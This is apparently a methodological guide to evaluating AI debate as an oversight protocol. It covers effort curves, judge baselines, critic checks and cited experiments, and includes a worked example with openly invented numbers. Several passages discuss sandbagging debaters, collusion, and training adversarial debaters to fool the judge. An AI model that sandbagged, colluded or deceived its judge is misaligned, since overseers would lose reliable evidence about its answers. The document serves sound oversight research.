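An effort curve plots judge accuracy against the amount of elicitation, such as the number of drafts per argument (N) or the number of training steps. If both sides always get the same N, the curve doesn't show which side is causing accuracy to change, so the evaluator should also strengthen one side at a time. Accuracy should rise as the honest side improves and fall as the dishonest side improves, until it levels off in each case. If accuracy is still changing at the highest N the evaluator can run, the result applies only to debates at that N and doesn't support a general claim about the model or the protocol.

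Small changes in accuracy are hard to detect. With 400 debates at each level and accuracy near 70%, the margin of error on the difference between two levels is about six percentage points. Using the same questions at every level usually narrows this margin.

A flat curve is the result that evaluators hope for, but full strength is only one explanation. The selector may be unable to tell a good draft from a better one, so extra drafts are wasted. A sandbagging model may leave its decisive argument out of every draft. Or both sides may be improving equally. Some further tests help to separate these cases:

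| Further result | Likely reason for the flat curve |
|---|---|
| Both sides' ratings rise against fixed opponents | Both sides are improving at a similar rate |
| The rejected drafts contain better arguments | The selector is poor |
| Fine-tuning raises the ratings | Sampling had not brought out the full ability, with or without intent |
| None of these | Full strength, or sandbagging that survived the training |

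Planted flaws can expose some of the sandbagging in the last row, but a model that recognises the flaws as planted will look the same as one arguing at full strength.

The curve can also depend on the judge. Khan and colleagues extended their debates to as many as six rounds. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy stayed high but was no better than after one or two rounds. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell significantly after the second round. An evaluator using only the weaker judge might have concluded that longer debates made the debaters worse.

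Without an answer key, the evaluator can plot only win rates, which may keep rising while accuracy falls. This happened to the solver trained without a critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the accuracy curve on similar questions with known answers.

### Agreement between debater models

If the same judge reads debates on the same questions by two different sets of debaters, conflicts between the verdicts limit how accurate the judge can be on average, even when nobody knows the answers. With two possible answers, exactly one of two conflicting verdicts is wrong, so the judge's average error rate across the two sets is at least half the share of questions on which the verdicts conflict. If they conflict on 30% of the questions, average accuracy is at most 85%, and the judge can't be 90% accurate with both sets.

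Agreement between verdicts does not put an upper limit on the error rate. In one of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge's verdicts with and without rebuttals differed on 13.4% of problems, which proves an average error rate of at least 6.7%. The true rate was above 22% in both versions, but most of the mistakes were the same, so they did not show up as disagreements.

Different debaters can lead a judge to the same wrong answer because their training left them with the same blind spots. The judge may also have settled on an answer before reading any of the arguments.

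### The judge working alone

To rule out that last possibility, the evaluator should ask the judge for its answer before the debate. If an upper limit is available, such as the judge's accuracy when it can read the hidden text, the share of the possible improvement that debate achieved is

(accuracy with debate − accuracy alone) / (upper limit − accuracy alone).

For the model judge in the hidden-story experiment, this is (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62%. Starting accuracy matters just as much with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessing claims about COVID-19 were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

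If the judge is no more accurate with the debate than without it, the evaluator can't present the verdict as something the debate established. Higher accuracy removes that objection but doesn't show that both sides argued well, since a dishonest debater that gives up easily will also make the judge more accurate.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge. A proposer wrote a solution to a problem, and a critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution. The researchers used 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to check the solutions, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example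 grids and producing the exact output grid.

They scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge that approves everything can still have high accuracy if most solutions are correct. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of a judge's "correct" labels that are right with the share of correct solutions it identifies. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that always approves has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%.

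The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself, among a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
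| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, which made consultancy work better. The last two results are not statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about three to five points.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In one programming problem, the larger Qwen model's critic pointed out that the solution accepted totals that no valid tree could have. The judge worked out the minimum, built a new test case and correctly rejected a program it had approved without a critic. In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly objected that the program failed when the input was 0. The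 judge wrongly replied that the code handled this case separately, and approved the program with 99% confidence. The figures for how often judges checked claims come from another model's labels of the transcripts, which no person has verified, but the drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be due to sampling.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether it read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. An evaluator who uses extra drafts on rebuttals may get a flat effort curve even if the debaters could argue much better. Those drafts would be better used on the opening criticism.

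### An advance check on the critic

Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring the critic's lead over the judge on a small set of questions with known answers, and using debate only if the critic is ahead. This is cheap, since in their experiments a critic's opening and a verdict cost between about $0.002 and $0.76 per problem once the solutions had been written.

However, with only five pairings, a measure unrelated to the outcome would still rank the three successes above the two failures one time in ten. The researchers also considered other measures, such as the judge's own ability and how much better a model is at checking solutions than at writing them, and considering several measures makes a chance match more likely. They present the result as a hypothesis.

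Part of the result also follows almost automatically from the critic's lead over the judge. A judge that adopts the critic's view will beat its own unaided score by roughly that lead, and on the three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own score. No pairing tested what happens when the critic has a lead but the judge doesn't check its claims, which would be more useful to know. On both unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no real lead, so even a judge that copied it perfectly would have gained nothing.

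The check is better at stopping a hopeless evaluation than at approving a good one. A small sample can reveal only a large lead. With 120 puzzles, the researchers could measure the gain from debate only to within about eight points either way. A critic may also do well in the advance check and then hold back in the debates used for the verdict. The researchers caution that their condition doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides, where a debater may have to argue against what it believes.

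### When the judge is the limit

If the judge gains little from a debate, the evaluator can give the same debates to a different judge to find out whether the debaters or the judge need improving. Elasky and colleagues did this with the larger Qwen pairing, replacing the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had played the debaters. The judge's score on consultancies rose from 69% to 81%, but the score on debates rose only from 83% to 84%, so the critic was probably limiting the debate score.

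The opposite happened in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, where copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only researched them. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
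| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The debater was the same for every judge, so weak arguments can't fully explain why Gemma lost 25 points while GPT-5.2 gained five. An evaluator who used only Gemma as a judge would have had to discard the verdicts, and might have wrongly blamed the debater.

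Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who started with a false belief about the general topic, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who started with a true one. After a debate, 20.7% of people had switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4.4% had switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in consultancies, switches in the two directions were about equally common.

The researchers also gave model judges a false belief through their instructions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons, so some judges may have stayed in character even when the debate persuaded them.

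Carro and colleagues suggest this may be because debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the model judges probably knew many of the relevant facts from training. The debaters may still have been too weak, since a better honest argument might have convinced even Gemma.

When the judge is what limits accuracy, taking several votes may help. In the hidden-story experiment, taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by four points. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and found that a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time. But when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss the debate until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

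The evaluator can also report confident verdicts separately. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 94% of the time, and these verdicts covered 65% of the questions. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when no opponent tests the argument. In the consultancies that Carro and colleagues ran, people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell.

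### From an average result to a worst case

All of these checks describe the average behavior of the particular debaters the evaluator used. Carro and colleagues make this point about their own study, in which the debaters argued for fixed statements and never looked for the claims that would fool the judge most easily. To learn about the worst case, an evaluator can build a debater to defeat the oversight process, meaning the judge, the rules and any other help the judge gets.

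This requires questions on which the evaluator knows more than the judge will. They could come from a specialist field that the judge hasn't studied, or from past events whose outcome the judge doesn't know. The judge sees only what it would see in real use. Suppose the debater chooses its own answer, as the proposer does in the code and puzzle debates. The evaluator then trains it with the reward

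αR_judge − (1 − α)R_true.

R_judge is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if not, R_true is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and α is a number between 0 and 1. When α is 1, this is ordinary training to convince the judge. Lowering α increases the penalty for being right.

With α at 0.7, the debater gets a reward of 0.7 when the judge accepts a false answer, 0.4 when it accepts a true one, 0 when it rejects a false one, and −0.3 when it rejects a true one. If the judge accepts 90% of true answers and 60% of false ones, the average reward is 0.33 for true answers and 0.42 for false ones, so training favours false answers. If the judge accepts only 40% of false answers, their average reward falls to 0.28, and true answers earn a higher reward even for a debater with a reason to lie.

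The evaluator trains debaters at several values of α and looks for the least accurate debater whose answers the judge still accepts about as often as an ordinary debater's. Suppose an ordinary proposer is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 75% of its answers. If an adversarial proposer is right only 30% of the time and the judge accepts 74% of its answers, the judge's approval offers almost no protection against it, however good the average result was.

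In debates with assigned sides, the dishonest debater can't choose to argue for the correct answer, so the evaluator can train it to win against the strongest available honest side. Testing for collusion is harder, because the evaluator has to train both debaters to protect a false answer while appearing to argue, and it isn't obvious how to define success for such a pair.

If an adversarial debater succeeds, evaluators should not claim that the process is safe against a model trying to deceive it, though they can still make a claim about average accuracy with ordinary debaters. An adversary's failure is less conclusive, because a better adversary might have succeeded, or the model may have chosen not to exploit a weakness it had found. Training adversaries from several different models makes both possibilities less likely.

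### A worked report

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to know whether debate helps a weak judge tell which of two summaries of a medical study is accurate. The evaluator has 400 pairs of summaries with known answers, and the judge is right 58% of the time without debate. Two copies of the same model debate, and each side gets 1, 4 or 16 drafts per argument.

| | Dishonest side, N = 1 | Dishonest side, N = 4 | Dishonest side, N = 16 |
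|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side, N = 1 | 70% | 63% | 59% |
| Honest side, N = 4 | 75% | 68% | 64% |
| Honest side, N = 16 | 76% | 69% | 65% |

Accuracy ranges from 59% to 76%, but both extremes come from giving one side sixteen times as many drafts as the other. When both sides get the same number of drafts, accuracy falls from 70% to 68% and then to 65% as that number rises. The benefit of extra drafts for the honest side has almost levelled off, with accuracy rising only one point between 4 and 16 drafts. Over the same interval, extra drafts for the dishonest side still lower accuracy by about four points, so it may fall below 65% if both sides get more drafts.

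The evaluator therefore fine-tunes the dishonest side and runs it against the honest side, with sixteen drafts each. Accuracy drops to 59%. A second pair of debaters, from another developer, leads to different verdicts on 24% of the questions, so the two pairs can average at most 88% accuracy, which is consistent with the other results. The margin of error on a difference between two accuracies is about seven points, so 65% is only just distinguishable from the 58% the judge gets alone, and 59% isn't distinguishable from it.

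The evaluator may write:

> When both sides wrote sixteen drafts per argument, the judge was right in 65% of debates, compared with 58% when it worked alone. Its accuracy was still falling as the dishonest side improved, and dropped to 59% when we fine-tuned that side. We have not shown that debate helps this judge against a more skilled liar.

The evaluator may not write that debate raises accuracy to 76%, or that the judge can reliably pick the accurate summary.

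The same grid works for a single study when nobody knows which of two summaries is accurate. Summaries A and B replace the honest and dishonest sides. If the judge picks whichever side had more drafts, its choice depends on effort and the question remains undecided. If it picks A in all nine debates, the evaluator can report that result and whether the judge already preferred A before reading any debate.
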